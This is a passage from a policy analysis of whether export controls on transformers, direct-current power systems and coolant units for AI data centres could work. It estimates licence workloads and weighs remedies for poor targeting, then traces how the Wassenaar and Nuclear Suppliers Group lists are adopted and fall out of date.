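|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, low | 5.9 GVA | 596 GVA | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1% |
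| Transformers, high | 20% of value | 80% of value | 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% |
| Direct-current systems, low | 10.5 GVA | 15.4 GVA | 0.1 | 0.3 | 19% |
| Direct-current systems, high | 10.5 GVA | 15.4 GVA | 0.5 | 0.05 | 87% |
| Coolant units, low | 50% of units | 50% of units | 0.3 | 0.9 | 25% |
| Coolant units, high | 80% of units | 20% of units | 0.9 | 0.9 | 80% |

For transformers, the low case is probably closer to the truth. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* reports Wood Mackenzie's estimate that American demand since 2019 has risen 274% for generator step-up transformers, which connect power stations to the grid, and 116% for substation transformers. Step-up transformers are often well above 100 MVA, so the entry would catch the fastest-growing part of the market even though these transformers go to power stations rather than AI facilities.

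The rows for direct-current systems use UPS capacity as a stand-in for the load AI racks will need, and count electric-vehicle chargers as the only other source of demand. Including ships and hydrogen plants would lower both results. The low case assumes that only a tenth of AI capacity uses 800 V in large cabinets, and even that is high for 2026.

An entry can also fail despite a high hit rate. Suppose makers of coolant units rename their products until only 30% of shipments meet the design clause, whoever the buyer is. Both c and f fall to 0.3, so the hit rate in the high case stays at 80%. Officials would see few wasted applications, but the entry would miss 70% of the units going to AI facilities.

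### Licence applications per year

China's transformer exports show how large the workload could be. China exported 64.6 billion yuan (about $9 billion) of transformers in 2025, at an average of about 205,000 yuan each, according to Yicai Global. That is roughly 315,000 transformers. If China listed all of them and a typical application covered ten, its licensing office would receive about 31,500 applications a year, slightly more than the American office processed for all products in 2025.

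A threshold of 100 MVA would remove nearly all of these, because the average exported transformer costs about $28,000. Assuming a 100 MVA unit costs $2 million, China's $9 billion in export revenue would cover at most 4,500 of them. If such units make up half of that revenue and each licence covers two, Chinese exporters would need about 1,100 licences. Exporters elsewhere would need another 750 if they export the same share of their output as China does.

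In the high case, American AI facilities buy 5.3 GVA of listed direct-current systems a year, which would require 53 applications if each order supplies a 100-megawatt building. Chargers that meet the entry total only 0.8 GVA, but they would require about 385 applications if each charger is rated at 1 megawatt and each order contains two. The hit rate is 87% by capacity but 12% by number of applications, because AI developers place much larger orders than charging companies.

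Coolant units would follow the same pattern. If the world adds 10 gigawatts of AI facilities a year and liquid removes about 80% of the heat, those facilities would need 8,000 units of 1 megawatt each. If other buyers take another 2,000 and 90% of the units in each group meet the entry, there would be about 520 applications a year, assuming AI facilities order 100 units at a time and other buyers order four.

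| Source of applications | Per year |
|---|---|
| All of China's transformer exports, no threshold | 31,500 |
| American licensing office, all products, 2025 | About 30,500 |
| EU individual licences, all dual-use products, 2024 | 18,549 |
| China's transformer exports of 100 MVA or more | 1,100 |
| Coolant unit entry, worldwide | 520 |
| Direct-current entry, American demand only | 440 |

Licensing offices could therefore handle all three entries, at least while the thresholds stay high. For comparison, the US government expected the one-year suspension of a single rule on blacklisted companies' affiliates to avoid 245 applications, according to Policy Risk's *One-Year Halt on Tighter Export Rules for Watchlisted Firms*. The entries would burden ordinary trade mainly because each shipment matters so much. A delayed application for a 300 MVA transformer could hold up a city's power supply,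 and most applications under the transformer entry would be of this kind.

### Remedies for a poor hit rate

Governments could keep an over-broad entry and soften its effects. The table applies four remedies to the invented example with f = 0.3, in which the entry catches 3,180 shipments and only 180 go to AI facilities. The last column assumes that the remedy also lets half of those 180 escape individual review.

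| Remedy | Assumed effect on the 3,000 other shipments | Applications | Hit rate | Hit rate if half the AI shipments escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3,180 | 6% | Not applicable |
| Exclude sales to utilities | Removes 70% | 1,080 | 17% | 9% |
| Quantity threshold per site | Leaves 500 | 680 | 26% | 15% |
| General licence for declared buyers | Covers 80% | 780 | 23% | 13% |
| Notification in place of a licence | None | 0, but 3,180 notices | 6% | Not applicable |

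An exclusion note for utilities would exempt the largest group of ordinary buyers, and exporters could apply it easily because they know whether their customer is a utility. But utilities also build many of the substations that supply AI facilities, so the AI developer may never buy a transformer itself. The note could be written not to cover substations that serve a single customer, but then a utility would need a licence to connect a smelter. Some developers also own power plants, like the one at Abilene, and could claim to be utilities.

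A quantity threshold would require a licence only when deliveries to one site exceed a set total, such as 500 MVA in a year. The United States adopted a threshold of this type for chips on 19 November 2026. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" to companies based in China and certain other countries. TPP, or total processing performance, measures a chip's computing power. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which would draw about 1 megawatt.

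A threshold that low would be useless for transformers, because a 1-megawatt site needs transformers no larger than an office tower's. The chip rule also adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so a company can't avoid it by dividing its chips among several buildings. Officials can look for the link because computers that work together have to exchange data, but transformers at two sites have no such connection.

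Somebody also has to add up each developer's purchases, because a developer can buy from makers in five countries, and each maker sees only its own sales. An earlier American chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, gave this job to the buyer under one of its exceptions. Buyers had to certify that they would follow the terms and notify the government when they reached their maximum for the year, according to JD Supra. An honest buyer can track its purchases more accurately than any exporter can, but a buyer with a secret facility wouldn't report it. The government never enforced the rule and has now rescinded it.

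A general licence for declared buyers would let utilities and other known companies register once and then import freely. The United States created something similar for data centres in 2024. American companies can ship to an approved foreign data centre under one general authorisation instead of many individual licences (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The host country's government has to give assurances about the security of the technology. For grid equipment, registration would work best for large utilities in rich countries. A small utility in a poor country might be the last to register, even if it needs a transformer soonest.

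Declared buyers can also be fronts, as the real Chinese customers named in the MKS applications were. General licences for whole countries have a different problem. The United States takes roughly 95% of Mexico's transformer exports, according to the Climate Leadership Council, so a Mexican general licence for American buyers would free almost all of that trade. But the United States also has the most AI facilities, and the licence would free every shipment to them.

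With notification, the exporter tells the government what it is shipping and where, then ships it without waiting for approval. The new American chip rule allows this for some exports. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the user's parent company is American and the exporter files monthly reports. But under notification, officials learn about a suspicious shipment only when it is too late to refuse it, and they may never notice it among thousands of notices for ordinary substations.

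That weakness matters less for verifying an agreement on AI than it would for a weapons programme. Investigators looking for an undeclared facility mainly want its address, and they have years to find it while it is being built. Governments could combine notification with a general licence, so that ordinary buyers would get their transformers without delay. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's guidelines, members can already require reports on the use of general licences, and exporters are expected to keep records of the goods, date, quantity and end-user. But a notice is only as reliable as the end-user it names, and governments would still have to justify the paperwork for so much harmless trade.

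### What no wording can change

Ordinary data centres buy the same equipment as AI facilities. If they make up half of the data-centre market, as the estimates above assume, an entry that excluded every utility, factory and hospital would still have a hit rate of only about 50%.

Buyers can also use more common equipment instead. A developer who can't get an 800 V power system can install 54 V shelves, and one who can't get a large coolant unit can install several small ones. Each substitute adds expense or takes up more floor space, but the facility still works.

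Using below-threshold versions would be even easier. A site that needs 1,200 MVA could buy twelve transformers of 100 MVA, all listed, or thirteen of 99 MVA, all unlisted. A maker could also offer a 499 kW power system or a 990 kW coolant unit. Unlike the 599 Hz cap on frequency converters, these limits would only slightly inconvenience the buyer, because a large facility can be built from small machines. Lowering the threshold would catch the smaller machines, but it would also raise f and cover the ordinary trade that the high threshold was meant to exempt.

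The hardest limit is domestic supply, because equipment that a company makes and uses in one country never meets an export control. The highest possible coverage of all AI facilities in a country is therefore:

c × share of the equipment that the country imports

The Climate Leadership Council estimates that the United States imports roughly 80% of its large power transformers and 50% of its distribution transformers. With c at 0.9, an entry could cover at most 72% of the large power transformers and 45% of the distribution transformers at American AI facilities, and only if every supplier country applied it. Both figures could fall if American factories expanded. China makes more transformers than the rest of the world combined, so a developer there does not need to import them, and coverage could be zero.

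## How entries are adopted and kept current

An entry for the power or cooling equipment of AI facilities would go through the same procedure as an entry for lathes. One member government proposes it, and technical experts from the other members negotiate the wording. The members adopt it at their yearly plenary if none objects, and each then puts it into national law. The process usually takes well over a year.

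### From proposal to plenary

Wassenaar's members negotiate in private, but *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009) describes the process from interviews with delegates and prints a sample proposal. A government drafts a proposal in winter and circulates it in early March. The form has thirteen sections, including the technical justification, an answer to each selection test and a date for reviewing the entry. Members considered about 60 proposals a year when Evans was writing. Their experts meet for two weeks in spring and two more in autumn, with informal bargaining in between, and the plenary in December ratifies what they agree. By custom, a government has to withdraw and rewrite a proposal that has failed for three years.

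The sample proposal, from February 2007, would have lowered the limit for one efficient type of fibre laser from 100 watts to 5 if the laser's light covered a very narrow band of frequencies. The proposing government argued that such lasers could run on batteries and serve as portable weapons for dazzling soldiers, and that only the United States made them. They had been on sale for about four months. A government that wanted to list coolant distribution units would have to name a comparable military use on the same form.

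Experts settle some thresholds by bargaining. In talks on thermal cameras between 2002 and 2004, the United States wanted to exempt only cameras that produced 5 images a second or fewer, too few to follow a moving soldier. Others wanted 30, the normal rate for video. They settled on 9 the night before the plenary, because a British manufacturer's product ran at 8 and Britain was prepared to veto the whole change. Germany, France and Switzerland all have large makers of electrical equipment and could defend them in the same way, so the consensus rule gives ordinary grid trade some protection.

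The NSG also decides by consensus. Its Consultative Group can ask a Technical Experts Group whether to add or delete entries, whether any parameters are obsolete, and whether the lists take account of new technologies, according to the NSG's description of itself reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Members created the expert group in 2013, at the end of the review that widened the frequency converter entry.

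The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes agreed changes on its website after each annual plenary and sends a consolidated text to the IAEA every three years. Each government can apply a change after the annual notice or wait until the IAEA publishes it. A change agreed in 2023 could therefore take effect in one country that year and in another only after 21 April 2026. Until then, makers of the same machine in the two countries could face different thresholds.

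### From plenary to national law

The EU's latest list shows how long the Wassenaar route takes. The first date in the table is the usual date for proposals, and the others are actual dates.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Governments circulate proposals | Early March 2025 |
| Wassenaar plenary | 3–4 December 2025 |
| European Commission adopts the new EU list | 14 September 2026 |
| EU list takes effect | 20 November 2026 |

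The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object before publication, and either can extend that period by another two. In the EU, about 20 months passed between proposal and law. Norway copies the EU list into its own regulation, so its exporters wait longer, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026). Countries that use the Wassenaar list directly can apply changes at once.

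### Whether the regimes' purposes fit

An entry about AI would fall outside the NSG's nuclear purpose. Wassenaar's purpose is broader, and a supporter could make a reasonable military case for such an entry there. As members of Wassenaar, EU governments have already committed to controlling chips designed for data centres. They also control machines for cleaning the wafers used to make chips, and these machines are no more directly related to weapons than a data centre's power supply is.

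Wassenaar's test for listing an item concerns how much a military capability depends on it. Few firms can make the most advanced chipmaking tools, and a chip factory can't replace them with off-the-shelf equipment. An army's data centre, by contrast, can run on ordinary transformers and small coolant units. The case for listing is therefore strongest for equipment that only dense AI racks need, and weakest for transformers.

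Western governments have listed power equipment before. CoCom, the Cold War committee that preceded Wassenaar, restricted exports to communist countries. Its 1958 list had a group for diesel engines and electric generators, and its 1960 list had one for electrical and power-generating equipment. During the Korean War, members had broadened the lists on the grounds that Soviet economic and military power were the same thing. European members preferred to control only goods that contributed directly and significantly to military strength. In 1990 CoCom started from an empty list and required a justification for every item.

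Wassenaar inherited the narrower approach, and listing transformers because armies need AI would return to the broader one. Members still remove goods that fail the military test. In December 2025, they removed underwater vision and lighting systems and certain temperature sensors, which they now consider to have no military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

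The drafting guidelines, which Evans reproduces, advise against controls that treat the same item differently according to its use, such as a note exempting chips for civil cars and trains. An exclusion for transformers sold to utilities would also go against this advice. Members do make exceptions, and a delegate who helped revise the guidelines struggled to find an entry that followed them perfectly.

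Governments that wanted the entry to help verify an AI agreement would probably need a new arrangement. It would need its own purpose, so that "significant" meant significant for a large AI facility, and it would need the main equipment producers as members. It would also need an office to combine licence records from different countries, because a developer can split its orders among them. The NSG's Trigger List is a useful model because it makes international inspection a condition of supply. Members of the new arrangement could similarly refuse to supply listed equipment unless the buyer declared the site where it would go.

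Governments could set up a group like the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) fairly quickly if they agreed on the danger. The NSG published its first guidelines about three years after its first meeting, but was then inactive until 1991. A list of fast-changing equipment could go badly out of date during a similar gap if the group had no duty to review it.

### The deadlock in Wassenaar

Under the consensus rule, Russia can veto any Wassenaar entry. A European Commission white paper of January 2024 referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies, according to the National Law Review. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025) states more directly that Russia has vetoed updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Because the talks are confidential, outsiders can't tell which proposals Russia stopped or whether other members opposed them too.

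Despite the deadlock, the Arrangement's members still updated or clarified entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites at the December 2025 plenary. The next plenary was due in December 2026, but no outcome had appeared by 5 December.

France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden adopted their own national lists of emerging technologies, which differ in wording and coverage. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that other EU members can also require licences for items on these lists. A control can therefore spread without a decision by all 27 members, but exporters have to follow several lists at once.

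The Commission then found a way to put blocked items on the common EU list. Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* quotes the legal basis, which lets the Commission amend the list in line with commitments that member states have accepted as regime members. On 23 May 2025 the member states confirmed such commitments among themselves without waiting for a Wassenaar decision. The first "500 series" entries followed in November 2025 and included quantum computers and chips with a total processing performance of at least 6,000. On 15 April 2026 the member states notified the Commission of further commitments, which led to the EU-only additions in the November 2026 list.

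Governments could use this route for AI power equipment without Russia's consent, but EU members would still have to accept the commitment as Wassenaar members, so they would probably need a military justification. The entry would also bind only exporters in the EU. Britain, the United States and the EU introduced parallel controls on coolers for quantum computers during 2024 and 2025, and these can work because few countries make the equipment. If a similar group of countries controlled transformers, most of the world's production would remain uncontrolled.

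### Which producers are members

The table shows the membership of some important producers of electrical equipment.

| Producer | NSG | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, since 2004 | No |
| United States, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland | Yes | Yes |
| Mexico, Türkiye | Yes | Yes |
| India | No, but has declared that it follows the guidelines | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | No |
| Taiwan | No | No |

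China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose purpose excludes AI facilities, but not to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose purpose might be stretched to include them. Because China makes about 60% of the world's transformers, a Wassenaar entry could cover at most 40% of production, even if every other producer applied it. It would cover an even smaller share of the transformers bought for secret facilities, because a developer with something to hide would have a strong reason to order from China, while an honest one might still order from Germany and accept the paperwork. Licence records would then mostly describe facilities that governments already knew about.

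China could apply the entry voluntarily, because any government can copy Wassenaar's lists, but as the largest exporter it would have the most sales to lose. Taiwan and Brazil are also outside Wassenaar, which matters less for transformers, although Taiwan's Delta Electronics makes the newer solid-state equipment that a narrower entry might cover.

### How computers outgrew their limits

Agreeing on a threshold doesn't keep it useful, because ordinary products improve. Computers are the clearest case. CoCom controlled every digital computer until 1969 and later set limits on speed. In September 1991 its members adopted a measure of their own, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and listed computers that reached 12.5. Evans gives the successive limits, which Wassenaar's members continued to raise after 1996:

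| Limit in MTOPS | Increase over the previous limit |
|---|---|
| 12.5 (1991) | Not applicable |
| 260 | 21 times |
| 710 | 2.7 times |
| 2,000 | 2.8 times |
| 6,500 | 3.3 times |
| 28,000 | 4.3 times |
| 190,000 (2002) | 6.8 times |

The limit rose about 15,000-fold over eleven years, doubling roughly every ten months, while computing power doubled only every 18 to 24 months. A limit that kept pace with computing power would have reached only about 570 to 2,000 MTOPS by 2002. Members were therefore also decontrolling a growing share of the market. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they stopped considering what its engineers could build themselves and tried instead to exempt whatever was on general sale.

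Delay made the limits harder to set. A change could take two years or more to go from proposal to law, so a threshold set at twice the speed of the best ordinary computer could be out of date by the time it took effect. Delegates therefore had to guess how fast computers would become. One American defence official agreed with Evans that a PlayStation games console had met the 1996 definition of a supercomputer.

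Buyers could also combine small machines. In 1994 two engineers answered a NASA call for a cheap, fast computer by connecting 16 ordinary ones. By the early 2000s, free software had made such clusters much easier to use, and anyone could exceed the limit by adding unlisted machines. In 2000 the US audit office, GAO, collected ten alternatives to the MTOPS limit, including a measure of the power a computer dissipates, and noted that most of them did not address clusters. Buyers could get around a limit on modular power and cooling equipment in the same way, without special software.

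Differences in licensing also caused disputes. The United States argued for low limits in Wassenaar, then issued general licences for much faster computers. European governments couldn't match this under EU rules, so their exporters were at a disadvantage. An AI entry that relied on general licences to avoid burdening utilities could cause the same problem. Strict licensing also encouraged foreign competition. India, for example, developed its own version of an American Cray supercomputer after the export was delayed.

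In 2005, Wassenaar's members replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", set a limit of 0.75 trillion operations a second, and put more weight on controlling software and know-how. They no longer expected hardware controls to stop a determined buyer, only the most blatant purchases. A single H100 chip now runs at dozens of times that limit.

The EU's recent controls apply to chips as well as to the computers that contain them, so a buyer can't avoid them by ordering a cluster's parts separately. The 2026 entry also covers data-centre chips with a processing performance from 1,600 up to 6,000 if the ratio of that figure to the relevant chip area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. A chip that scores 3,000 is listed if its relevant area is 500 square millimetres, because the ratio is 6.0, but not if the area is 600. This kind of rule suits chips because performance for a given area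 is close to what AI developers pay for, whereas power equipment is less closely linked to computing.

### The laser limits of 2026

A threshold can rise while the sensitive products stay listed, as industrial lasers show. The table gives the power above which Wassenaar's members list continuous-wave lasers with wavelengths of 975 to 1,150 nanometres. Single-mode lasers can focus to a smaller spot than multimode ones. The 2007 figures come from the sample proposal in Evans, and the recent ones come from the National Law Review.

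| Type | 2007 | Before the 2026 change | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-mode, general limit | 150 W (100 W if efficiency exceeds 12%) | 1 kW | 2 kW |
| Single-mode, bandwidth below 40 GHz | Same as above | 500 W | 500 W |
| Multimode | 2 kW (500 W if efficiency exceeds 18%) | 2 kW (1 kW if efficiency exceeds 18%) | 3 kW |

The general power limit for single-mode lasers rose about 13-fold in 19 years, far more slowly than the computer limit. Car makers, shipbuilders and aerospace companies often use these lasers, so raising the limit exempts much ordinary trade from control. Members used bandwidth and beam quality to keep some powerful lasers controlled while relaxing the power limit. They kept the 500-watt limit for lasers with very narrow bandwidths and added a 1.5-kilowatt limit for bandwidths between 40 and 100 gigahertz. They extended an exemption to industrial multimode lasers of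 up to 40 kilowatts if the beam quality is low enough.

### How AI power and cooling entries would age

The 700 to 900 V entry for direct-current systems could go out of date in two ways. First, ordinary products, most likely lorry chargers, could come to meet its criteria, as happened with computers, and with battery cells before members raised their limit this year. Second, AI developers could move to a design that the entry doesn't describe. If they adopted 1,500 V, their new equipment would be more powerful than the old but would not be listed. Removing the upper voltage limit would prevent this, but would also extend the entry to the converters used with many grid batteries.

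Such changes can happen faster than the regimes can respond. The maximum power draw of an Nvidia rack has risen by more than half between recent generations. If a government proposed an entry in March 2027 and the process took as long as it did for the 2025 changes, EU exporters would have to comply from about November 2028. By then, on Nvidia's schedule, the 2-megawatt power centres would have been on sale for more than a year, and new solid-state transformers would be due the year after.

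Coolant distribution units would probably pose less of a problem at first, because makers are building larger ones and a minimum capacity of 1,000 kilowatts would still cover them. But warmer coolant or a different way of cooling chips could make the fixed 4-degree approach temperature a poor measure of a unit's capability.

A transformer threshold would last longest. A rating of 100 MVA will mean the same thing in twenty years, and grid voltages change slowly. Unfortunately, the threshold would be stable because transformers serve every kind of buyer. Designers are still changing the properties that distinguish AI equipment, such as compactness and unusual voltages.

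Members could set an expiry date for an entry or tie its threshold to a published benchmark, one of the ideas GAO collected for computers. The thermal camera agreement included a note that let members revisit it after two years. Under the consensus rule, however, a single member can end a control that expires unless everyone renews it. If an entry instead stays in force until everyone agrees to change it, one member can preserve a threshold that has come to cover ordinary chargers and grid equipment.
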